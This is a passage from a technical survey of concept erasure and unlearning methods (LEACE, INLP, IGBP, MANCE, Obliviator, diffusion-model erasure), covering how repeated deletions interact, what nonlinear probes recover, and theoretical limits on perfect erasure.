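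This procedure is von Neumann's method of alternating projections, which converges to the projection that deletes both directions. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) sketches a modern proof, in which the error shrinks with each sweep by a factor of the squared cosine of the Friedrichs angle, the smallest nonzero angle between the two subspaces. Here the subspaces are what remains after deleting a and after deleting b, and the angle between them is the angle between a and b. *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2010) shows that after n sweeps, a vector of length 1 is at most c²ⁿ⁻¹ from its limit, where c is the cosine of this angle, and that this maximum can be reached. B's gap is 0.8 times the maximum.

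| Cosine between a and b | B's gap left after one sweep | Sweeps until less than 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 48% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 39% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 133 |

When the directions are nearly parallel, deleting direction a already removes most of B's gap, but the remaining gap hardly shrinks from one sweep to the next.

Repeated sweeps shrink the second dimension but delete it only in the limit. After any finite number of sweeps, a new probe could still recover B, unless the remainder had become so small that it was lost to rounding error.

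The order of removal matters for almost any pair of concepts. Two orthogonal projections give the same result in either order only if the Friedrichs cosine between their subspaces is zero (*On the optimal error bound for the first step*, 2019). Someone who has to use two erasers fitted to the original activations should therefore apply the one for the more important concept first.

### Refitting or removing both at once

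The simplest remedy is to measure B's gap again after deleting a. The new gap, b − 0.6a, is perpendicular to a, so deleting it removes the rest of B without restoring anything along a. INLP's successive directions are perpendicular for a similar reason, and concept scrubbing likewise refits its erasers from layer to layer.

The other remedy is to delete the whole plane that contains a and b. LEACE can do this if each example has a stacked label, such as (gender, race), which the derivation in *LEACE* allows. The matrix of covariances between activations and labels then has a column for each concept, and the formula deletes every direction the columns span, so each concept is linearly guarded.

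When fitted on the same data, both remedies give the same map. This holds for mean projection because a and b − 0.6a span the same plane as a and b. It also holds for LEACE, which subtracts what a linear regression predicts. Regressing on one score, then on the part of a second score that the first doesn't predict, leaves the same remainder as regressing on both together. The order of removal therefore doesn't matter once the second eraser is refitted.

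Requests to remove concepts may arrive months apart. One can still remove the concepts jointly by storing the covariances for each old concept, adding a column for the new one, and recomputing the eraser for the original activations.

Erasing concepts with stacked labels can leave their combinations detectable. Suppose one feature is 1 for white men and Black women and −1 for white women and Black men, with all four groups equally common. The feature averages zero for each gender and each race, but it averages 1 for Black women and −1/3 for everyone else, so a linear probe can partly pick out Black women. Preventing this requires a separate label for each of the four groups, which can differ in three directions instead of the two covered by stacked labels.

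*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) extended INLP to several attributes by intersecting the nullspaces of their classifiers. It warns that the rank of the data falls rapidly when the classifiers predict combinations of attributes. Ten binary attributes produce 1,024 groups, whose averages can differ in up to 1,023 directions, more than BERT's 768 dimensions.

### How long the first erasure lasts

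In the example, A's gap stayed at zero whatever happened to B. This is true of every later affine edit, meaning multiplication by a matrix P and addition of a constant vector d. If activation x has zero covariance with the label z, then

Cov(Px + d, z) = P Cov(x, z) = P × 0 = 0.

P can be oblique, badly fitted or designed for an unrelated concept. It can even bring back variation along a, as deleting b did in the example, where what remained of B's gap had a component of −0.38 along a. A new linear probe for A would still do no better than a constant guess, although someone who checked only the scores along a might conclude that A had returned.

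The protection ends at the next nonlinear layer, which can create a new gap between the averages, as it did in the concept-scrubbing example. If someone scrubs A from every layer and later adds an eraser for B at layer 3, they have to refit the erasers for A at all later layers. Scrubbing several concepts from a network therefore requires a joint eraser at each layer.

A change in the data can also undo the erasure. In the earlier nurse and surgeon example, LEACE left only the score 6m − p, where m is the profession coordinate and p is the gender coordinate. The score averaged zero for both genders because two thirds of the women and one third of the men were nurses. If half of each gender were nurses, the averages would be −4.25 for women and 4.25 for men, and a linear probe could predict gender again.

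### What joint removal costs

Joint removal deletes every feature in the span of the concept directions, including features that neither deletion alone would have damaged much. Suppose a network uses the direction a − b, where a and b are concept directions, for an unrelated purpose, and this direction has a cosine of 0.45 with a and −0.45 with b. Deleting either a or b leaves 89% of its length, but deleting both removes it completely.

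Deleting a and then the old b leaves 54% of this feature. That 54% lies in the same dimension as what is left of B's gap, so no linear method can remove all of B and keep this part of the feature.

SPLICE does not solve this problem, because it cannot protect a task whose covariance with the activations lies in the span of the deleted gaps. Each added concept makes the span larger, so a task's covariance is more likely to lie in it.

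### Edits to weights can undo each other

Most experiments with long sequences of deletions edit a model's weights instead of its activations. They usually remove a fact, a person or an artistic style, and researchers judge the result by what the model writes or draws, without using a probe for a labelled class.

Activation edits and weight edits also combine differently. Successive activation edits multiply, as in P₂P₁x, so a vector that the first edit reduces to zero stays zero. Weight edits add, so a weight matrix W becomes W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, where each Δ changes the output for some inputs. If Δ₁ redirects the input c₁ to a harmless output, the second edit shifts that output by Δ₂c₁. Unless this shift is zero, it can move the output further from the original or back towards it.

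Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, found a case of the latter. Schessl used AI Engram, a method that calculates which part of the weights holds a fact and subtracts it, to delete three facts in turn: that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the pancreas makes insulin. The table shows how well Qwen2-0.5B could still complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability of each token in the right answer, measured in nats.

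| Stage | Loss | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 0.05 | 95% |
| After deleting the Eiffel Tower fact | 8.91 | 0.01% |
| After deleting the Colosseum fact | 5.21 | 0.5% |
| After deleting the insulin fact | 4.85 | 0.8% |

The right answer became about 58 times as likely as it had been just after its deletion, but remained very unlikely. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss rose after the second deletion, then fell to 9.88 after the third, down from 13.20. TinyLlama-1.1B showed little change, but it had given the right answer a low probability even before any deletion.

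This is thin evidence that facts return in general. It comes from three models with at most 1.1 billion parameters, one sequence of deletions and a single deterministic run per model. The return of the fact was not among the four predictions Schessl registered in advance. The edits to Qwen2-0.5B were also large enough to damage the model throughout. In one version of the experiment, deleting the Colosseum fact raised the loss on the insulin fact from 2.2 to 15.2. Without a comparison to random edits of the same size, it is hard to tell whether the Eiffel Tower fact came back or its loss just drifted.

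Schessl's results on order are more consistent. In all three models, swapping the order of removal changed the weights more for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, which are both in Paris, than for the Eiffel Tower and the inventor of Python. The difference between the two orders was 81–100% of the size of the whole edit for the first pair and 47–68% for the second. In Qwen3-0.6B, the order for the two Paris landmarks also determined whether the model could still produce the Colosseum's location, with a loss of 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other.

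Calculating all the deletions on the original model also gave different weights from recalculating each deletion after the previous one, and the difference was 61–71% of the total edit size. Recalculating did not reliably reduce the damage. In Qwen3-0.6B, it raised the loss on the Louvre fact by 6.93, while the deletions calculated in advance raised it by 2.82. Refitting is therefore a less reliable remedy for weight edits than for linear edits to activations.

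### Longer sequences of deletions

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that deleted material can return in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*. They removed up to 300 training photographs of faces, one at a time, from an image generator. A photograph counted as forgotten if the model's reproduction of it differed enough from the original. The table shows the share of initially forgotten photographs that the final model could reproduce again, averaged over three training runs.

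| Method | After 50 deletions | After 300 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| LASTING | 0% | 3.1% |
| SISS | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| FU | 0.7% | 19.1% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 49.8% |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 52.3% |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 53.9% |

No later deletion reused the forgotten photographs. Testing immediately after each deletion would have been misleading, because at that point EraseDiff's reproductions resembled the originals less than any other method's did. A better warning sign was whether the model could still easily reconstruct slightly altered versions of the photograph. LASTING, the method Kim and colleagues propose, searches for such versions and deletes them instead of the exact original. These results concern single photographs, and a broad concept may behave differently.

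Deleting knowledge from language models involves a similar trade-off between keeping old deletions and preserving other knowledge. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied four successive deletion requests to a model trained on news articles. With an existing method, SimNPO, the score for knowledge meant to be kept fell by 37.1%. Adding a term that separates the activations of texts to forget from those of texts to keep reduced this drop to 3.0%. But with this term the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over the four requests, while with SimNPO alone it rose from 0.556 to 1. The combined scores ended close together, at 0.489 and 0.460.

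With some methods, the model also relearns content removed in earlier steps. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) found this tendency in one baseline in a three-step test, while its own method kept the earlier content forgotten.

A fact that seems to return may also never have been fully removed. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a model after a method called RMU was used to delete 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. Direct questions elicited only 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and also adding questions that gave the fact and asked for the event raised it to 100%. When they used their own method instead, all these questions together elicited 4%. They report that their method also balanced forgetting and retention best among those they compared, whether they deleted topics together or one after another.

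### Many concepts in image generators

In image generators, the small side effects of each removal add up. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. Each edit redirected a name to the word "person" and also slightly changed the output for unrelated prompts.

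How fast these changes accumulate depends on their directions. If each of 100 edits moves an unrelated output by 1 unit, the total movement is 10 units when the individual movements are all at right angles to each other, and about 78 units when every pair has a cosine of 0.6.

Wu and colleagues added two constraints to an existing method, SPEED. One stops the edits from changing the output for "person", and the other projects each new edit away from the main directions of earlier ones. The table shows how often another model recognised the celebrities, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far images for unrelated prompts differ from those of the unedited model.

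| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| SPEED, projecting away from earlier edits | 1.5% | 63.7% | 59.7 |
| SPEED, protecting "person" | 3.5% | 65.2% | 48.6 |
| SPEED, both constraints | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

Both constraints help, but protecting the shared replacement word helps more, and combining them adds little. Much of the damage therefore came from redirecting every name to the same word. Deleting directions from activations without replacing them avoids this problem.

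Other methods remove several targets together during image generation. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) introduced AdaVD, which projects away from all the targets together and still removed them reliably with 40 targets. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, modified AdaVD to spare features that the targets share with other concepts. When they removed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, other images changed less than with AdaVD, but Mickey's removal was weaker. The score for how well the images matched Mickey's name fell from 26.57 to 22.55, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.93.

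This more likely happened because the method spared features that Mickey shares with the concepts it protects than because several characters were removed together. Upman and colleagues never removed Mickey alone, but adding SpongeBob as a third target left Mickey's score at 22.56, and Snoopy's score was almost the same whether they removed one, two or three characters.

In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) erase a concept with two projections. The first finds a replacement for the target among combinations of safe concepts. The second protects other concepts by restricting the weight edit Δ so that Δc = 0 for every concept c on a protected list, and therefore for every weighted sum of those concepts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 85.9% to 0.8%, averaged over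 ten objects. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 points. With an earlier method that only penalises changes to protected concepts, the erased object was still recognised in 7.8% of images, and accuracy on the others fell by 6.7 points.

The remaining 2.4 points of damage occur because the guarantee covers only one matrix. The model adds information about each word's position to its vector and mixes the vectors of different words, so the edited matrix never receives exactly the vectors on the list. On FLUX, a newer model, Zhang and colleagues edited the word vectors themselves, and the damage fell to 0.6 points.

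These experiments removed one object at a time. To remove several in sequence, one could add each erased concept to the protected list so that later edits don't change its new output. But the list's span would then grow with every request, and the rule cannot edit a new target that lies inside that span.

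## What nonlinear probes recover after linear erasure

LEACE and mean projection make the average activation the same for every class, whether they remove one concept or several. The classes can still differ in other ways, and nonlinear probes can use those differences to tell them apart.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

Suppose activations have a single coordinate, with class A at −1 and 1 and class B at −3 and 3. Both classes average zero, so no linear predictor achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess, although a hand-picked threshold could still beat chance. A quadratic probe can separate the classes, because x² − 5 is −4 for every point in A and 4 for every point in B. A neural network needs only two hidden units to separate them, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. Their sum is |x|, which is 1 for A and 3 for B.

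Repeating the linear erasure does not remove the information that nonlinear probes recover. The coordinate has zero covariance with the label, so LEACE subtracts nothing, and the next INLP classifier learns to make the same prediction for every input.

Differences in spread also add up across dimensions. If both classes are normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 in A and 9 in B, the best quadratic rule classifies 74% of examples correctly with one coordinate and 99% with ten independent ones. In activations with hundreds of dimensions, nonlinear probes can therefore recover a concept almost perfectly even when linear probes can't detect it. This would explain why nonlinear probes recovered gender from word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection.

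### Leakage in 13 language models

Avitan and colleagues compared erasers on activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased sycophancy, gender or safety from each model, which gave 39 settings, each with 7,200 training and 2,400 test examples. After each edit, they trained a new probe with 128 hidden units and measured leakage, the number of points by which the probe beat always guessing the majority class.

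They also limited the damage by allowing each method to lower accuracy on a control task by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. For methods that work in rounds, they reported the round with the least leakage among those within the limit. All the methods in the table except LEACE and INLP target information that linear probes miss.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings within limit | Leakage, 10-point limit | Settings within limit |
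|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.6 | 39 |
| LEACE + covariance step | 9.6 | 30 | 8.9 | 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 9.4 | 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 2.7 | 39 |
| AmbCE++ | 5.7 | 20 | 9.8 | 33 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 1.6 | 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 39 |

The number of settings within the limit, which Avitan and colleagues call coverage, matters because the averages leave out the other settings. The 1.6-point average for MANCE++ excludes six settings in which every round did too much damage. The average for AmbCE++ is worse under a looser limit only because it includes 13 more settings.

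Avitan and colleagues also tested running MANCE after another eraser. LEACE, INLP and IGBP alone leaked 19.1, 15.2 and 11.5 points in this test, and running MANCE afterwards cut their leakage to between 1.5 and 1.8 points at the 1-point limit. The figures for the three methods alone are somewhat higher than in the main comparison, perhaps partly because the main comparison counts a probe that does worse than the majority guess as negative leakage, while this test uses absolute values. That would not explain the difference for LEACE, which had no negative results, so its two figures probably come from separate runs.

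The two tests conflict more seriously over Obliviator. In the main comparison, it stays within the 1-point limit in all 39 settings but reaches chance in only 13, so the other 26 are failures because of leakage. In the second test, it stays within the limit in only 13 settings, all of them at chance, and the other 26 are failures because of excessive damage. The results for individual settings agree with the main comparison.

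INLP's advantage over LEACE comes almost entirely from sycophancy. In Mistral-7B, LEACE left 37.0 points of leakage for sycophancy and INLP left 0.3. For gender, LEACE left 31.2 and INLP left 29.5, and for safety INLP did slightly worse than LEACE. Deleting two more directions after LEACE also brought probe accuracy on sycophancy in this model down to chance, so the remaining information seems to lie in a few directions, which INLP may have deleted in its later rounds. Avitan and colleagues also report the best round for each method that works in rounds, including INLP, while LEACE produces only one edit. They chose the best round using the same test examples on which they report the results, so the methods that work in rounds probably look better than they would on new data.

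### Moving activations to a probe's boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extended INLP to nonlinear probes with iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). Each round trains a small neural network whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other. It then computes the gradient g, the direction in which the score rises fastest at x, and moves the activation to

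x′ = x − f(x)g/|g|².

For a linear classifier without a constant term, g is the weight vector at every activation, and the formula is the projection that INLP uses. A neural network's gradient varies with the activation, so each activation moves in its own direction. If the network behaves linearly along the way, the activation lands on the boundary, where the score is zero. Otherwise, it lands only near the boundary. The next round trains a new network on the moved activations.

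In the one-coordinate example, a network could learn the score |x| − 2. IGBP would then move 1 and 3 to 2, and −1 and −3 to −2. The two classes now coincide, but the sign of x, which is unrelated to class, is preserved. A linear projection would have to delete the whole coordinate.

On the GloVe word vectors, a new nonlinear classifier recovered gender with 69.9% accuracy after IGBP, compared with 94.4% after INLP. On BERT's activations for the biographies, accuracy was 69.7% after IGBP and 95.8% after INLP. Both IGBP results are still well above chance. IGBP also did less damage to the biography activations, lowering profession accuracy from 79.9% to 78.8%, while INLP lowered it to 75.7%.

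### Deleting the directions of unequal spread

The covariance step in the table measures differences in spread directly. After LEACE, Avitan and colleagues compute each class's covariance matrix, subtract one from the other, and project out the two directions in which the variances differ most. They call this covariance matching, although it deletes directions instead of making the covariances equal.

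| Average leakage | Sycophancy | Gender | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 13.3 | 20.4 | 22.2 |
| LEACE + covariance step | 0.3 | 14.8 | 11.5 |

Deleting two directions is enough only if the difference in spread is concentrated in them. In the example with ten coordinates, deleting two leaves eight, and the best rule is still right 98% of the time. Avitan and colleagues report that deleting a third direction did not reduce leakage further and began to lower accuracy on the control tasks.

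Even equal covariances would not stop every nonlinear probe. Suppose half of class A is at −1 and half at 1, while three quarters of class B is at 0 and the rest is split evenly between −2 and 2. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but they share no values, so a nonlinear probe can still separate them. To stop every probe, an eraser has to make the classes' entire distributions equal.

### Matching whole distributions

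Some earlier methods add nonlinear features to the activations and then apply a linear eraser. This protects the concept only from probes that are linear in the chosen features. In the first example, adding x² turns the activations into (x, x²), with class averages (0, 1) and (0, 9). A linear eraser replaces the second number with a constant but leaves x alone, so a new probe can square x to recover the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) raises this objection.

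Obliviator, an erasure method, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is the sum of squared covariances between pairs of smooth functions, one of the activation and one of the label, chosen to covary as strongly as possible. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the label are independent, in which case no probe, linear or nonlinear, can beat a constant guess.

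Each round has two steps. The first trains a neural network to transform the activations so that they have low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original activations, the previous round's activations and, if available, the task labels. The second step picks functions of the new activations that covary most with the information to be kept, among those that have zero covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

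Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator until the best of several nonlinear probes was close to chance. On three datasets, the best earlier methods had left probe accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance. When Obliviator had the task labels, it removed race from activations for tweets with little loss of task accuracy, but the losses were larger without the labels. Task accuracy also fell less in some newer models. In DeepSeek, erasing gender from activations for the biographies lowered profession accuracy only mildly when Obliviator had the profession labels.

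*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a nonlinear criterion to choose a linear eraser. Its method, LEOPARD, learns a single orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes. This discrepancy compares the average similarity of two points from the same class with that of two points from different classes, where similarity falls with distance. With the kernel used in the paper, the discrepancy is zero only if the classes have identical distributions.

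The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD works better when a version of LEACE removes the class-mean gap first, as in these results for the biographies:

| Dimensions kept, out of 768 | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no edit) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Bringing the gender probe close to chance therefore removed 618 dimensions and lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points. A linear projection has to delete every coordinate whose distribution differs between the classes, even if the coordinate mostly encodes unrelated information. This may be why two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, did better on tweets. They lowered race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, compared with 57.2% and 70.2% for LEOPARD with 15 dimensions.

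### Steps restricted to natural directions

MANCE follows a probe's gradient, as IGBP does, but restricts each step. Avitan and colleagues assume that the activations of natural inputs lie near a thin, curved surface, and that moving off this surface damages other information. They run 60 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of a nonlinear probe at every activation, retraining the probe every eighth round.
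2. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations, and the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in these directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
4. Move the activation to x − λ(u·x)u, choosing λ so that it moves at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

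If λ were 1, the last step would be an ordinary projection. MANCE++ applies LEACE and the covariance step before the first round.

To test whether the restriction matters, Avitan and colleagues built AmbCE++. It has the same starting point and kind of probe as MANCE++, but it uses the full gradient and sets λ to 29.31, the average value in MANCE++. With the 10-point limit, it left 9.8 points of leakage, close to the 8.9 points left by LEACE and the covariance step alone. In six settings, every round exceeded even this limit. Avitan and colleagues conclude that the restriction to natural directions accounts for MANCE++'s success.

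The comparison does not isolate the effect of restricting the step's direction, because AmbCE++ also drops the limit on its length. Suppose an activation's neighbours are 10 units away on average, so MANCE moves it by at most 1 unit. Then λ is about 33 if the activation's component along u is 0.03, and 0.5 if the component is 2. With λ fixed at 29.31, AmbCE++ would move the second activation by almost 59 units. If u were the same for every activation, this step would multiply the component by −28.31 instead of deleting it, which a new probe could easily undo. A fairer test would keep the limit on length and drop only the restriction on direction.

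### Whether the damage builds up again

Nonlinear erasure avoids some of INLP's waste, but its damage also accumulates. When Iskander and colleagues ran more rounds of IGBP on tweets, the sentiment classifier's bias fell quickly and then levelled off, while its accuracy kept falling slowly. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that past a certain point, deleting more dimensions hardly improved the erasure but did considerable harm. MANCE++ reached chance in 19 settings when control accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 1 point, and in 35 when it was allowed to fall by up to 10.

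How much of a concept can be erased without too much damage depends heavily on what else the activations have to preserve. Avitan and colleagues also erased 40 attributes from activations for photographs of faces. After LEACE, a new probe could still tell whether a face was male, beating the majority guess by 37.3 points. With a 5-point limit, MANCE++ reduced this leakage to zero when the control tasks were the five attributes least correlated with being male. When the control tasks were the five most correlated attributes, such as lipstick and heavy makeup, the leakage stayed at 37.3 points. Each test used only 300 photographs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

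Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In the earlier example, two thirds of the women and one third of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. If the edited activations contain no information about gender, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of women and men as nurses. If that share is one half, at least one sixth of each group gets the wrong label. When the groups are equally large, no other share gives a lower total error, so the best possible accuracy is 83%.

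Akbari and colleagues take the mild losses on DeepSeek as a sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. This explanation can apply only to losses beyond the minimum that the correlation imposes. The correlation limits a classifier's final accuracy, not the size of the drop, so a classifier that already makes many mistakes may still lose little.

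### What a failed probe proves

With a 5-point limit, MANCE++ reduced the gender probe's accuracy to chance in 12 of the 13 language models. This is surprising because a probe could still identify most professions, and gender should be partly predictable from profession. Weak test probes may partly explain the result. They had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, while the probes inside MANCE had 512 units and trained for 800.

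After LEACE, the probe for gender in Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 53.9%, exactly what always guessing the majority class would give. After the covariance step deleted two more directions, a new probe reached 60.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the first probe must have missed information that was already in the activations.

The GloVe experiments also show why one probe's failure is weak evidence of erasure. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP, a distance-based support vector machine did no better than chance. Iskander and colleagues trained the same type of probe on the same words and labels after their own run of INLP, and it reached 94.4%. Reporting the best of several probes, as Akbari and colleagues do, is safer, but a stronger probe might still recover the concept.

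No fixed set of probes can show that all information about a concept has been erased. Suppose the class depends on whether an even number of 20 independent coordinates are positive, with each sign equally likely. Any 19 of the coordinates contain no information about the class, but all 20 together determine it, and ordinary training can easily miss such a pattern. In a more extreme case, activations could contain an encrypted copy of the label that no practical probe could read without the key. There is no sign that language models do this, but a guarantee against every probe has to come from a proof about the distributions of the activations.

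### The most that perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves an upper limit on how much information can survive if nothing about the concept does. Let A be the concept, X the original activation and Z the edited one. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify the activation, and H(X|A) is the number still needed once the concept is known. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. The theorem states that

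if I(Z;A) = 0, then I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

It has four conditions:

- The eraser sees only the activation, not the label.
- There are finitely many possible activations and classes.
- Each possible activation occurs in only one class.
- There are more possible activations than classes.

The proof uses the fact that the activation determines the class, so the information Z gives about X is the sum of what it gives about the class and what it gives about X once the class is known. The first term is zero, and the second is at most H(X|A). The third condition also implies that H(X|A) = H(X) − H(A), so perfect erasure must discard at least H(A) bits. For a concept with two classes, H(A) is at most one bit.

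Suppose there are four equally likely words, two for each gender. Specifying a word takes two bits. An eraser can map the first word of each gender to one output and the second word of each gender to another. The output then reveals nothing about gender and keeps one bit of information about the word, which is the most any eraser can keep while removing all information about gender.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* hypothesizes that an eraser can reach the limit only if the classes have the same probabilities, possibly in a different order, as they do here. For other cases, it proposes a random map that erases the concept perfectly but keeps less than the limit allows. The hypothesis is correct for erasers that always give the same output for the same input, but a random map with more outputs can reach the limit even when this condition isn't met.

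For example, suppose the two words for women have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the two for men have 0.9 and 0.1. The eraser can use three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for both genders:

| Word | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word for women | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second word for women | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First word for men | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second word for men | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

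The output contains no information about gender, but anyone who knew both the output and the gender could work out the word. If both genders are equally common, the map keeps about 0.73 bits, which equals H(X|A).

The theorem limits the loss to at most one bit but doesn't account for whether the lost information is useful, so even a loss that seems tiny compared with the 618 dimensions LEOPARD deleted could matter. An eraser could reach the limit by giving female nurses the same output as male surgeons, and a classifier could then no longer tell the professions apart. The eraser also needs to know how probable each activation is, but most real activations occur only once in a dataset. The paper's method therefore estimates these probabilities from samples, and its guarantee of perfect erasure depends on the estimates being right.

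### Whether linear erasure is enough for the model

*LEACE* suggests that nonlinear methods may not be necessary, because interpretability research has found that networks often encode features in linear subspaces. If a model reads a concept through a linear map, information that only a specially trained nonlinear probe can find may not affect the model's behaviour. But *LEACE* also notes that hiding a concept from a family of probes stops a model from using it only if those probes are expressive enough relative to the model.

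The refusal experiments partly support the linear view, since deleting one direction was often enough to change a chat model's behavior. But a model's layers are nonlinear. Two hidden units could separate the classes in this section's first example, and each layer of a language model has thousands. In the concept scrubbing example, a single nonlinear step turned a difference in spread into a new gap between the averages, which later layers could detect with a linear operation.

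Iskander and colleagues offer some evidence that ordinary classifiers use what linear erasers leave behind. They measured the true-positive-rate gap, here in percentage points.

| Eraser | Gap between genders, biographies | Gap between races, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 30.2 |
| INLP | 13.5 | 17.6 |
| RLACE | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| IGBP | 9.9 | 9.2 |

IGBP may have narrowed the gaps by removing differences within each profession that linear erasure can leave behind. A linear classifier can also use those differences, so the smaller gaps do not prove that the classifiers used gender or race nonlinearly.

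A direct test would put the activations back into a language model, once after linear erasure and once after nonlinear erasure, and compare the model's behaviour. The experiments on IGBP, Obliviator, LEOPARD and MANCE used only probes, separate classifiers and measures of similarity. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator can change the number of dimensions, so its output may no longer fit into the model. MANCE keeps the number of dimensions the same, so it could work for this test.
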